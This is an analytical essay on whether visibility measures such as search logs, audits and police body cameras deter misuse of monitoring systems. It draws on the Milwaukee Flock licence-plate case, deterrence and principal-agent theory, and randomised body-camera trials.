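# Does making watchers visible constrain the misuse of AI monitoring systems?

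## What it means to watch the watchers, and how to tell whether it works

Police forces, intelligence agencies and companies run systems that record where people go, what they write and whom they meet. Some people with access use these systems for private or forbidden purposes. A common remedy is to make the watchers' conduct visible by logging their searches, filming them on duty, publishing records or giving inspectors a right of access. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives people with access more to misuse, because software can now read licence plates, recognise faces and sort messages in volumes no human staff could handle.

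A case from Milwaukee shows that search records can fail to prevent misuse but still help expose it. The city's police use roadside cameras from the company Flock Safety, which photograph passing vehicles' licence plates and feed a database officers can search. Josue Ayala, a police officer, used the system 179 times to look up the cars of a woman he had dated and of another person she had dated. The department required a reason for every search, and Ayala typed "investigation" each time. According to FOX6 News' *Flock search misuse* (2026), the department did not discover the misuse itself. One of the two victims entered a plate number on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search records, and then went to the police. Ayala resigned and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and in July 2026 a judge gave him a year's probation and a $500 fine.

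A record of what Ayala was doing existed the whole time. It did not stop him, though it later led to his conviction. It is unclear whether officers will misuse the system less if they know that outsiders can read such records, or whether the records only help to catch a few of them afterwards.

### The terms

A watcher is a person or organisation that operates a monitoring system or can search what it collects. Ayala and the Milwaukee Police Department were both watchers. A watcher is visible when someone else can see what the watcher does with the system.

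Misuse means use that breaks the rules governing the system, whether deliberately, as in stalking, or through carelessness. Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a list kept by an American civil liberties law firm, includes at least 56 apparent breaches in Alexandria, Virginia, most of them searches without a case number or an adequate explanation. Authorised abuse means harmful use that the rules allow. The Barbed Wire (2025), a Texas news outlet, reviewed search records and reported that some local police were using plate readers to support federal immigration enforcement. Where law and department policy permit such searches, a person who thinks them wrong is objecting to authorised abuse, and an audit for rule-breaking will not flag them. Publication might still lead voters to change the rules, but that is a different process from catching an offender.

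A search log records who searched a monitoring system, when they did it, what they searched for and what reason they gave. Its coverage is the share of watchers' actions that it records (the term also applies to police body cameras). Coverage is rarely complete. A search log does not usually show what an officer does with the results. Police arrested a Florida trooper after he sent license plate data to others over Snapchat, according to the Institute for Justice. A log can also record a search under the wrong person's name. In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged an officer who had allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times.

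An auditor is anyone who reads the record to find misuse, whether an internal office, an outside body, a journalist or the person watched. A sanction is a penalty that follows proven misuse, such as loss of access, dismissal or prosecution. Sanctions for similar conduct vary widely. Ayala got probation, while a Texas officer who had also tracked a former girlfriend pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts and got five years in prison, according to USA TODAY's reporting in *One of Nation’s Most Prolific Flockers Sent to Prison for Misuse* (Money Talks News, 2026).

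Most people mean more than visibility when they talk about holding someone to account. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, not their actual imposition, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Under this definition, a search log that a city publishes but assigns nobody to read, and that leads to no penalty, would count as transparency but not accountability. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because informal consequences, such as bad publicity, matter too. The judge in Ayala's case mentioned the media exposure together with his acceptance of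 responsibility.

### Four audiences

Visibility is always visibility to somebody, and four audiences differ in what they know and what they can do.

The watcher's own managers see the most. They have the full log, they know which cases an officer is working on, and they can cut off access the same day. But they may be unwilling to look. Sometimes the offender is the manager. The Marshall Project (2026) points to cases in Kansas and Georgia where police chiefs were the accused. In Milwaukee, a detective who worked on an internal investigation into Flock misuse now faces charges of misusing Flock himself.

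An independent auditor has less reason to protect the department but also knows less about its work. Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission, a civilian body, is to audit a random sample of searches. If it sampled one search in a hundred, it would have about an 83% chance of picking at least one of Ayala's 179. But it would see only a plate number and the word "investigation", with nothing to show that the stated reason was false. If an officer had looked up a neighbour once, that search would have a 1% chance of being selected, and the commission would be just as unlikely to recognise it as misuse.

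The person being watched usually knows whether the police have any reason to follow her car, which an auditor does not. She also has the strongest motive to complain, but she must first suspect something and have access to the log. InvestigateTV, an American television news programme, reported on Bob Sklar, who typed in his own plate and found 63 logged searches. Steve Mann and Mir Adnan Ali call this watching from below sousveillance, which they define as monitoring by someone who is not in a position of authority over the person monitored. They define surveillance as monitoring by someone who is. A critical essay from the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, objects that they build legitimacy into the meaning of "authority", when the worst surveillance comes from people who can impose their will without any right to. The distinction is still useful because "watching the watchers"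 covers both a chief who checks on an officer and a citizen who checks on the chief.

The general public can compare departments, usually through the work of journalists, and can vote to change the rules or cancel the contract. It cannot fire anyone, and publishing a log for it to read may expose the people searched for and the investigations under way.

Opening a record to one of these audiences does not open it to the rest. After Ayala's searches, Flock began removing identifying details from the logs that agencies share, and Kilmer (2026), in *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner*, notes that the same conduct would now stay hidden from a victim who looked for it. Access alone is also not enough. Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, distinguishes nominal transparency, which satisfies the disclosure rules on paper, from effective transparency, which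 requires an audience that can obtain, understand and use the information. Heald adds that too much information can overwhelm readers, and that governments may overload them on purpose.

### Which AI monitoring

Three kinds of AI monitoring raise the problem. The most familiar is AI used to watch people through plate readers, face recognition, and software that analyses video or private messages. In The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, Flock puts its network at more than 120,000 cameras and 20 billion plate scans a month. An officer with a login can run a search without a warrant.

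AI companies also monitor their users and their agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. Software scans conversations for signs of crime or fraud and records what agents do, and some employees may be able to read the results. An employee who read a former partner's conversations would repeat the misuse in the Milwaukee case, but with more intimate material.

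The remaining family, systems for verifying how AI is developed and used, consists mostly of proposals. These systems would let a regulator, or a rival state under a treaty, check what a developer is doing, for instance by inspecting data centres or metering the computing power used to train a model. Inspectors with this access could steal commercial or military secrets, so the inspected party would want a record of everything they did. That party would be a company or government with engineers and lawyers to read the record, so it could audit its watchers far better than a woman who suspects an old boyfriend of using a monitoring system to track her.

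Most of the evidence on whether visibility restrains watchers is about police officers, civil servants and intelligence analysts, so applying it to AI companies or treaty inspectors means arguing by analogy.

### Why counts of misuse mislead

Anyone who studies misuse has to work from the cases that came to light, and their number depends on two things:

known misuse = actual misuse × chance of detection

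Making watchers visible should reduce misuse and make any that remains more likely to be detected. The number of detected cases can therefore rise or fall even when visibility works.

Suppose officers in a city misuse a database 100 times a year and each misuse has a 5% chance of detection, so on average 5 cases become known. The city then opens its search log to the public. Officers grow more careful and misuse drops to 40, but half of it is now detected, so the city counts 20 cases. Recorded abuse has quadrupled while real abuse has fallen by more than half. If the city later closed the log, misuse returned to 100 and detection fell to 10%, the count would drop from 20 to 10 even though real abuse had more than doubled.

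Knowing the chance of detection would make the count easy to correct. If that chance rose tenfold while the count rose fourfold, actual misuse must have fallen to four tenths of its old level. But estimating the chance of detection requires some idea of how many cases nobody detected, and the count leaves those out.

The number of officers accused of misusing license plate readers does not show how well safeguards work, because little misuse with good detection can produce the same number as widespread misuse with poor detection. The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged or accused, 46 of them in cases involving Flock's system. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the total infinitesimally small. Flock claims 140,000 active users, so 46 is about one in 3,000. If only 5% of offenders are identified, however, the true number is about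 920, or one user in 150. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, cited the use of audit logs to investigate a case as evidence that the safeguards work, while Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took the continuing abuses as evidence that they do not.

The Institute for Justice's database has since jumped to 279 incidents, though these include camera errors and wrongful stops as well as misuse. A large share are dated August to October 2026. Money Talks News attributes action against at least 27 police and sheriff's office employees to USA TODAY's reporting alone. The database tends to date incidents by when they were exposed rather than when they happened. The Texas officer, for example, is listed under August 2026, the month of his arrest, although he had followed his ex-girlfriend and people close to her for two years. A sudden increase in scrutiny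 therefore explains the jump better than a sudden increase in stalking. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because an auditor is more likely to catch an officer who makes hundreds of improper searches than one who makes only a few.

Criminologists know this difficulty from crime statistics. If a friendlier police force persuades more victims to come forward, recorded crime can hold steady while real crime falls. The people who keep the records may also have a stake in what they show. Seidman and Couzens, in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, argue that police figures don't measure crime adequately and that the way people use the figures affects them. They quote the psychologist Donald Campbell, who warned that officials will change how they keep records for political reasons once the public judges them by the numbers. A police department that has to publish its misuse figures has the same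 temptation.

### What a good test needs

*Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) urged governments to treat each reform as a trial, and to keep, change or drop it depending on whether it works. A trial of visibility needs a comparison group, an outcome that does not depend on the visibility measure, and enough time to see whether an effect lasts.

Milwaukee shows why a simple before-and-after comparison is not enough. After the Ayala case, the department tightened its audits and made every user reapply for access. It also removed most officers' access, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. If misuse falls there, the cause may be the audits or the smaller number of users. Reforms also tend to follow scandals, and an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one even without reform. Comparing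 departments that adopt a safeguard with those that do not can also mislead. About one in four agencies has turned on an optional Flock feature that scans searches for suspicious patterns, and the chiefs who chose it were probably stricter already. Random assignment addresses this problem because, if a lottery decides which officers or departments are scrutinized, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

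The outcome is harder to measure well. The number of offences a new audit finds is a poor measure, because the audit itself changes how many are detected. Researchers can instead run the same check on old and new logs, so that the chance of detection stays roughly constant and cancels out of the comparison. This works only while officers do not adapt. Officers who know what the check looks for can invent better reasons or borrow a login, and detection then falls unnoticed. Confidential surveys of officers avoid the logs but rely on candid answers. Researchers could also plant decoy records that no officer has a legitimate reason to open and count how often someone opens them.

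Early results can mislead in both directions. Flock introduced its scanning feature in April 2026 and soon reported that a department in Albany, Georgia, had fired five officers after the feature flagged signs of misconduct. Those dismissals show that it can detect misconduct, but whether the remaining officers behave differently will only become clear later, once they have learned how often anyone reads the alerts and what happens when someone does. Watchers may also get used to being watched. Mann and Ali expect people to stop minding sousveillance as it spreads, and the IEET essayist reports no longer being bothered by the camera notices on trains. Mann and Ali count this in favour of their proposal because it makes recording easier to accept, but it would also be a reason to expect a remedy that relies on officers' fear of exposure to become less effective over time.

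## Why visibility might deter abuse, and why it might not

The simplest reason to expect visibility to deter abuse is that people break rules less often when they think someone will catch them. The economist Gary Becker modelled this idea in 1968, and his model shows what else has to be true for exposure to change anyone's behaviour.

### The offender's calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 essay, treats offenders as ordinary people making a choice. A person offends if he expects more satisfaction from the offence than from spending his time some other way. Let P be his chance of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, Y his gain from the offence (including any private satisfaction), and U the function that turns money into satisfaction. His expected satisfaction from offending is

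P × U(Y − f) + (1 − P) × U(Y)

For someone who is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − P × f, so he offends when Y is larger than P × f.

Before a watcher suffers any penalty, somebody has to detect the misuse and somebody has to act on it. Let p be the chance of detection, q the chance that a sanction follows detection, L the loss from the sanction and b the benefit of the misuse. The threat of punishment then deters misuse when

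p × q × L > b

Suppose an officer would pay $200 to know where his former girlfriend has been driving. A sanction would cost him $20,000 in pay and prospects, and his department punishes half the offenders it detects. If it detects 1% of misuse, his expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $100, and he runs the search. If publishing the search log raises the chance of detection to 5%, his expected loss becomes $500, and he doesn't. But if the department punishes only 10% of the offenders it detects, his expected loss is $100 again, even with the log published, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 10% to deter him. If it punishes only 1%, his expected loss would just equal the $200 benefit even if detection were certain.

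Publishing a log affects p most directly. It may also raise q, since a chief finds it harder to ignore a case that newspapers have covered, and it may add embarrassment to L. Deterrence depends on the officer's own estimates of p, q and L. If he has never heard of anyone reading the log, he will act as if p were close to zero.

Raising p costs money because someone has to do the reading, but a harsher penalty seems to cost almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a society could save money by convicting very few of them and punishing those few very severely. Judges have tended to think that certainty matters more than severity, and Becker cites estimates for seven American felonies that support this view. In his model, this pattern implies that offenders like taking risks, but police officers and intelligence analysts may not, because they have careers and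 pensions to lose. If people dislike risk, the model implies instead that raising the penalty deters them more than raising the chance of conviction by the same percentage. A higher L can also lower q, because a chief who would readily suspend an officer's login for a month may look for reasons not to end his career.

The formula describes a single search, but Josue Ayala, the Milwaukee officer, made 179. Once an officer has done enough to lose his job, he has little more to lose from the next search, unless the penalty grows with the number of searches. Carelessness should be easier to deter. An officer who leaves out a case number saves only a few seconds, so b is tiny, and a small penalty should be enough if managers apply it.

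### Bentham's open doors

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to make inspection so easy that p would be high at almost no cost. His *Panopticon, or, the Inspection-House*, a series of letters from the 1780s, described a circular prison with cells around the edge and an inspector's lodge in the centre. Blinds on the lodge would keep prisoners from knowing whether anyone was looking, so each would have to assume that someone was.

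Bentham meant the design to control the staff as well. The head keeper could see his subordinates as easily as he could see the prisoners, and Bentham offered this as an answer to the question of who guards the guardians. Because the building made the keepers' duties easier, he thought their breaches deserved more "inflexible severity". He also expected the design to help visiting magistrates, who would see everything at once from the lodge. In an ordinary prison with 900 cells, a magistrate could open only one at a time, which gave the staff time to tidy up the worst of the others and coach the inmates.

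Bentham relied on the public to watch the head keeper himself. He wanted the doors open to anyone, "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". Whether visitors came to see a jailed relative or just out of curiosity, he thought they would assist a faithful keeper and serve as "witnesses and judges" of an unfaithful one. *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), a study of Bentham's political theory, finds that trust and distrust go together throughout his account.

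The argument is strongest where abuse is obvious to a stranger. A visitor can recognise a starving prisoner without training, but a stranger reading the one-word reasons in Milwaukee's search log could not recognise abuse so easily. Bentham also does not explain in the letter how the visitors' judgement would lead to a bad keeper losing his post, so he says much more about p than about q.

### Brin's two cities

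David Brin, an American scientist and novelist, would let everyone watch the whole city. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the opening chapter of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters and in the room where officers monitor the cameras. A policewoman in this second city arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows people are watching.

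Brin thinks nobody can stop cameras and databases from spreading, so the only open question is who gets to use them. In *On Surveillance and Privacy*, Brin (2010) says he spent a decade asking defenders of privacy laws for one case in history where such rules kept information from elites for long, and nobody has found one. He adds that criticism is the only known antidote to error and that leaders hate hearing it, so citizens have to be able to see enough to criticise them uninvited. His test is too demanding, however, because a rule can reduce snooping without ending it. Ayala's searches also counted as misuse only because there were rules on who may search for what.

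The most serious objection is that two people who can see each other equally well may not be equally able to act on what they see. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier gives the example of a police officer who stops someone and asks for identification. The officer can use the name to search databases, open a record or add the person to a watch list. Learning the officer's name gives the person no comparable power. Schneier suggests thinking of power as an exponent that determines how much a piece of information is worth. To take the metaphor literally, suppose a citizen has an exponent of 1 and the police have an exponent of 2. If each has 10 units of information, the citizen's are worth 10 and the police's 100. If both sides then open up and each has 20 units, the values become 20 and 400, so equal disclosure widens the gap from 90 to 380.

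Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replied that secrecy lets the powerful exploit such gaps even more. He adds that citizens can gain influence by joining campaign groups and by setting one elite against another, such as regulators against companies. If only dangerous elites were open to scrutiny, he expects that the elites themselves would decide who counted as one.

The two men disagree less about watching officials than about watching everyone else. Schneier wants cameras trained on police and on offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he gives an example of how recording officials can help. Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old suspect in a New York shooting, secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and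 the detective faced perjury charges. The recording mattered because a court was already hearing the case and prosecutors could charge the detective. If Crespo could have played it only to his friends, p would have risen but q would have stayed near zero.

Viola and Laidler go further than Schneier in *Trust and Transparency in an Age of Surveillance*, a 2022 collection on state surveillance. They warn that transparency can become a tool of social control under some conditions. One plausible example is a published search log that names the people searched for.

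### Which information helps

Economists describe the same problem as one between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A police department is the principal of its officers, and the public is the principal of the department. The principal usually sees the results, which depend partly on luck, but not how the agent behaved.

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that in this situation any extra information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. The principal can tie pay and penalties more closely to what the agent did, and the agent suffers less for bad luck. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, states the exact condition. A new signal y has value if and only if it carries information about the agent's conduct that the result x does not already contain. It is worthless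 when

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

where e is the agent's effort, f is the joint probability of result and signal, and g and h are the probabilities of each part. In words, given the result, the signal is just as likely whatever the agent did.

By this test, a search log with a free-text reason field is a poor signal. If honest and dishonest officers both type "investigation" 95% of the time, an auditor can't use the word to distinguish them. A required case number that the software checks against open cases would be a better signal. Suppose 90% of honest searches have a valid number and only 10% of abusive ones do. A missing number is then nine times as likely in an abusive search as in an honest one. If one search in a thousand is abusive, a search without a number still has less than a 1% chance of being abusive, so the auditor has a reason to look further but no grounds to punish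 anyone.

Holmström's theorem assumes that the principal acts on what she learns. It also describes a job with a single dimension, and real jobs have several. In the lecture, Holmström warns that strong incentives inside firms often backfire, and mentions Wells Fargo, an American bank where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. If a police department punished empty reason fields, officers might fill them in with invented reasons.

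In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat found a case in which seeing more does harm even though nobody is lazy or dishonest. He considers an expert who wants to appear able, and distinguishes observing the expert's action from observing its consequences. His numerical example is easier to follow as a story about an analyst who must report whether a suspect is a threat or harmless. Half of suspects are threats and half of analysts are good. A good analyst always recognises a real threat but can only guess about a harmless person, while a bad analyst guesses about everyone.

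If analysts report honestly, good ones are right three quarters of the time and bad ones half the time, for an average of 5/8. If the supervisor later learns only whether each report was right, analysts do report honestly, because being right is the best way to look able. But suppose the supervisor also sees what they reported. Anyone who calls a real threat harmless must be a bad analyst, because a good one never makes that mistake. Calling a harmless person a threat doesn't show that an analyst is bad, because good analysts do it too. An analyst who believes a suspect is harmless therefore does better by reporting a threat, so analysts stop reporting honestly. In the best remaining outcome, every analyst gives the same answer regardless of the evidence. They are right half the time, and the supervisor cannot tell good analysts from bad.

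Prat finds that revealing actions sometimes helps. If one kind of report reveals only slightly more about ability than the other, analysts stay honest and the supervisor learns more by seeing everything. He also shows that revealing actions is safer when the supervisor is likely to see the consequences too, because analysts who fear being seen to fail are less inclined to conform. Search logs lack this protection because they usually leave out what came of a search.

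Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that even observing the consequences of a decision can hurt the principal when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. If one suspect in ten is a threat, an analyst with no other evidence will be right 90% of the time if he says "harmless". But if missing a threat does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the principal would much rather he said "threat".

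The expert in Prat's model is trying to do his job and look good at it. The model therefore applies to legitimate work that requires judgement, and it does not imply that logs encourage stalking. It does give a reason to consider the work that is lost or distorted because of visibility, as well as the reduction in misuse.

### From exposure to consequences

Political scientists have asked what has to happen for released information to lead to a penalty. Jonathan Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, observes that transparency works through shame, so it may not affect people who feel none. He calls transparency "opaque" when the information released does not reveal how an institution actually behaves, and "clear" when it does. A monthly total of plate searches would be opaque, and a log that outsiders could compare with case files would be clear.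 Fox also distinguishes soft accountability, in which officials have to give answers, from hard accountability, in which consequences follow as well. A department can move from opaque to clear transparency without reaching hard accountability.

Catharina Lindstedt and Daniel Naurin tested a similar idea across countries in *Transparency Is Not Enough* (2010). They found that making information available does little to reduce corruption where people are poorly educated, few of them follow the news, or elections are not free and fair. Information that officials release about themselves also reduced corruption less than information from sources they do not control, such as a free press. Comparisons between countries cannot fully separate the effect of transparency from the effects of other traits that well-governed countries share, but the second finding is relevant to any police department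 that writes its own transparency report.

Exposure can also weaken the pressure it is supposed to create. In *Indignation or Resignation* (2014), Monika Bauhr and Marcia Grimes studied how transparency relates to people's trust in institutions, political interest and political involvement. In very corrupt countries, more transparency tended to go with resignation instead of indignation. They explain this as a collective action problem, because someone who learns that nearly all officials are corrupt may decide that complaining alone is pointless. If the same holds for monitoring systems, exposure should work best where misuse is rare enough to shock people. Residents who learn that their city's officers misuse the cameras every day, and that nobody has lost a job over it, may get used to the misuse.

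### What the evidence should show

If deterrence depends on p × q × L, a log or camera that never leads to a penalty should barely change the amount of misuse. The best test would compare departments that keep the same records but differ in how often they punish misuse. If misuse fell just as much in departments that never punished it, shame or conscience would be a better explanation than fear of sanctions.

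Visibility should also push misuse into channels that nobody records. Becker notes that offenders switch between offences as the risks change. The officer who faces an expected loss of $500 for a logged search could instead ask a friend in another agency to look up the plate. With a 0.5% chance of detection, his expected loss would be $50. Even if he counts the trouble of arranging the favour as another $60, the total of $110 is well below $500. Recorded misuse would then fall while total misuse stayed the same, so researchers have to look outside the recorded channel.

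Some watchers will give up legitimate uses, a problem called over-deterrence. Suppose an auditor reviews 5% of searches and wrongly punishes 1% of the honest ones reviewed. If a punished officer loses $20,000, each honest search carries an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $10. An officer who values the personal satisfaction of following a weak lead at $5 will skip it, even if the search might have helped find a missing child. A fall in searches could therefore mean less abuse or less legitimate work, so researchers also need to know whether officers solved fewer cases.

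Deterrence should fade if officers see no one punished. When a department announces a new audit, officers may guess that it will catch one misuse in ten, for an expected loss of $1,000 at the original q of 0.5. If they hear of no one in trouble after a year, their estimate may fall to one in a hundred, which reduces the expected loss to $100. The effect should last where auditors keep finding offenders and managers keep punishing them.

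Finally, visibility to superiors should do nothing to deter abuse that the superiors want. A chief who wants officers to follow protesters will not punish them for it, so q is zero however complete the log is. The log might even make things worse by letting the chief see who has obeyed. Only outsiders with power over the chief, such as courts, legislatures or voters, could make exposure a deterrent, and some of them may want the abuse too.

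## What the body camera trials found

Body cameras are a useful test of visibility because police departments have often let researchers assign them to officers or shifts at random. Most of these trials count how often officers use physical force and how often the public complains about them. None looks at database searches, the behaviour at issue in the Milwaukee case.

Officers wear the camera on the chest or on glasses, facing outward. Supporters expect it to deter misconduct because a recording makes detection more likely, and because people who feel watched tend to become self-conscious and behave more acceptably. The camera may also calm the person facing the officer, so if police use of force falls, it can be hard to tell whose behavior changed.

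### Rialto

The trial that made body cameras famous took place in Rialto, California, where the police department had 54 frontline officers. In *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) randomly assigned 988 shifts over 12 months to be worked with or without cameras. Officers on camera shifts had to record all their contacts with the public. Force was roughly twice as likely on shifts without cameras. Complaints fell from 0.7 per 1,000 contacts before the trial to 0.07 during it.

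The 90% fall in complaints is the weaker of the two results because it compares the department with its own past. About half the shifts had no cameras. If contacts were evenly split between the two kinds of shift, the complaint rate on shifts without cameras was at most 0.14 per 1,000 contacts, even if every complaint came from those shifts. That is still 80% below the old rate, so either the cameras improved behaviour on shifts when nobody wore them, or something else reduced complaints.

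The result for force comes from a randomized comparison, but it has weaknesses. The same officers worked both kinds of shift, so habits formed with the camera could carry over to shifts without it, which would make the cameras look less effective than they were. Officers also reported their own use of force, and the researchers counted reasonable force along with excessive force. Rialto is a single small department, and one of the three authors, William Farrar, was its police chief.

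### Washington, DC

A much larger trial in Washington, DC found no such effect. It randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019, *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*). The cameras arrived district by district, and the researchers measured each district's results for the first 212 days after cameras arrived. They published their analysis plan before they had the results, so they could not choose a method to suit them. Two of the three researchers worked for the city government, one of them in the police chief's office.

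Officers mostly kept to their assigned groups. Those assigned cameras uploaded about 663 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, according to a later *Errata* note. The main analysis covers 1,922 officers in the seven police districts and leaves out special units.

Officers without cameras reported 807 uses of force per 1,000 officers a year. Those with cameras reported 74 more, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 97 fewer to 244 more. Officers without cameras received 280 complaints per 1,000 officers a year, and those with cameras received 57 more (95% confidence interval from 24 fewer to 138 more). Neither difference is statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. The researchers also found small, statistically insignificant effects in each of the seven districts.

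An effect as large as Rialto's would have meant about 400 fewer uses of force per 1,000 officers, which is far outside the interval. The trial is less informative about the worst incidents because they are rare. Yokum and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* (2019) reports 36 incidents of serious force, including shootings and blows to the head with a weapon, per 1,000 officers without cameras, and 14 more per 1,000 with them. The interval for that difference runs from about 14 fewer to 41 more, so cameras could have cut serious force by more than a third without the trial detecting it.

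### The pooled evidence

*Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, combined 30 studies completed by September 2019, 20 of them randomised. Across 26 studies, cameras reduced police use of force by an average of 6.8%, but this result was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise). Across 22 studies, cameras reduced complaints against officers by an average of 16.6%, which was only just significant (the interval ran from a 30.0% fall to a 0.7% fall).

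Fewer complaints do not necessarily mean better policing. Video may discourage complaints from people who behaved badly in an encounter and encourage them from people whose case it would prove. Like other counts of known misconduct, complaints depend partly on how readily people come forward, and Lum and colleagues could not separate this from how officers behave.

The results for use of force also vary widely between departments. Given the spread between studies that the review reports, a department that adopts cameras could plausibly see force fall by half or rise by about 70%. Differences in how departments use the cameras may explain part of that spread.

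There is little evidence that cameras make officers give up legitimate work. Arrests fell by an average of 3.9% and activity that officers started themselves rose by 3.8%, but both intervals include zero. Stops and searches of pedestrians fell by 12%, but that estimate depends heavily on a study from Mesa, Arizona, where officers filled in forms about their own contacts on selected days. Without that study, the estimate is a 1% rise. More worryingly, assaults on officers and resistance to them rose by an average of 15.9%, though the interval runs from a 4.9% fall to a 41.3% rise. One theory is that self-conscious officers hesitate to take control.

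A more recent review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), written for the American Institutes for Research, combined 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras. It gives no separate average for cameras. The closest figure is an average for 13 studies of policies, which include the ten camera studies as well as studies of federal oversight, education requirements and limits on Tasers. These 13 studies averaged a 16% fall in force and complaints, taken together (interval from a 32% fall to a 4% rise). Five studies of training averaged a 5% fall (interval from a 27% fall to a 23% rise). Neither result is significant, and the intervals overlap too much to favor either kind of reform.

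Some studies of other reforms found better results than that average. Jefferys and colleagues cite two trials in which training officers to defuse tense encounters reduced force by roughly 30% to 50%, and a Chicago trial in which training them in fair treatment reduced it by 21% to 43%. However, few researchers have repeated these trials, and cameras also looked very effective when Rialto was the only randomised trial of them.

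| Evidence | Comparison | Force | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariel and colleagues, Rialto | Shifts with and without cameras (complaints: before and during the trial) | About −50% | About −90% |
| Yokum and colleagues, Washington | Officers with and without cameras | +9% (−12% to +30%) | +20% (−8% to +49%) |
| Lum and colleagues | 30 studies of cameras | −7% (−20% to +8%) | −17% (−30% to −1%) |
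| Jefferys and colleagues | 18 studies of reforms, ten of them on cameras | −11% (−25% to +5%) | −18% (−39% to +12%) |

Another experiment, in Miami Beach, tested whether making cameras more noticeable helps, by putting a conspicuous sticker reading "VIDEO & AUDIO" on some officers' cameras. The idea was reasonable, because in three studies cited by Lum and colleagues, most people could not remember whether the officer they met had worn a camera. According to Police1, a trade publication for police, the results challenge the assumption that more visible cameras reduce force further.

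### Who switches the camera on

Many departments let officers decide when to record, so an officer who expects to do something wrong can leave the camera off.

*Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reports on ten trials modelled on Rialto, covering 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. The rules required officers on camera shifts to start recording as soon as they left their vehicle to deal with someone, and to tell that person they were being recorded. Overall, cameras had no effect on the use of force. But some departments told the researchers that they were letting officers choose when to record, and camera data showed that some officers had recorded on non-camera shifts or failed to record on camera shifts. The researchers sorted the ten sites by how well officers had followed the rules.

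At the three sites where officers had no choice about recording, the use of force was 37% lower on camera shifts. At another three, officers chose when to record on camera shifts and carried no cameras on the other shifts, as instructed. The use of force at these sites was 71% higher on camera shifts. At the remaining four sites, officers used their discretion on both kinds of shift, and cameras made no difference to the use of force.

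To explain the 71% rise, the researchers suggest that officers switch cameras on when an encounter is already turning violent, and that switching one on at a tense moment may provoke the suspect. The first suggestion can't explain the rise alone, because the comparison covers all the force that officers reported on a shift, whether or not they filmed it, so choosing which encounters to film would not raise the total. Provocation could explain the rise, and so could more complete reporting, if officers are more careful to write down force that a camera has caught.

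The trials randomised which shifts had cameras, but not which departments in this comparison let officers choose when to record. A department that can make its officers follow the recording rules may also review the footage and discipline officers, and either practice could make cameras work better there. Two of the three sites with strict recording also had only 22 and 23 frontline officers.

Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern across a larger group of studies. Where officers had little or no discretion, force fell by 15.8% (interval from a 30.7% fall to a 2.3% rise). Where they had a lot, force rose by 22.1% (interval from a 4.0% fall to a 55.4% rise). Neither estimate is statistically significant by itself, but the trend across levels of discretion is. The biggest fall, 59.2%, came from two studies with moderate discretion, so force did not rise steadily with discretion. The review's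 30 studies include the same ten sites, so its support is only partly independent.

How officers used the cameras may matter more than what the policy said. In five studies where officers followed the trial's instructions closely, use of force fell by 29.2%, with an interval from a 46.4% fall to a 6.5% fall. In ten studies where they did not, it rose by 20.1%, with an interval from a 1.4% fall to a 46.2% rise. This is the most encouraging result in the review, but the studies were not randomly assigned to good or bad compliance.

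Washington's disappointing results are hard to explain by officers' discretion over when to record. Its officers had to start recording as soon as they received a call or began an encounter themselves. On 98% of days in 2016, the department averaged at least one video per call involving an officer assigned a camera. Despite this high coverage, use of force did not fall. Strict recording may be necessary for cameras to work, but it was not enough in Washington. Researchers would have to assign the recording rules themselves at random to settle whether discretion explains the results.

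### Why most trials found so little

Cameras may have little effect. An officer may forget the camera, or be too frightened or angry to care about it. But several other explanations are consistent with visibility working, and some can be tested.

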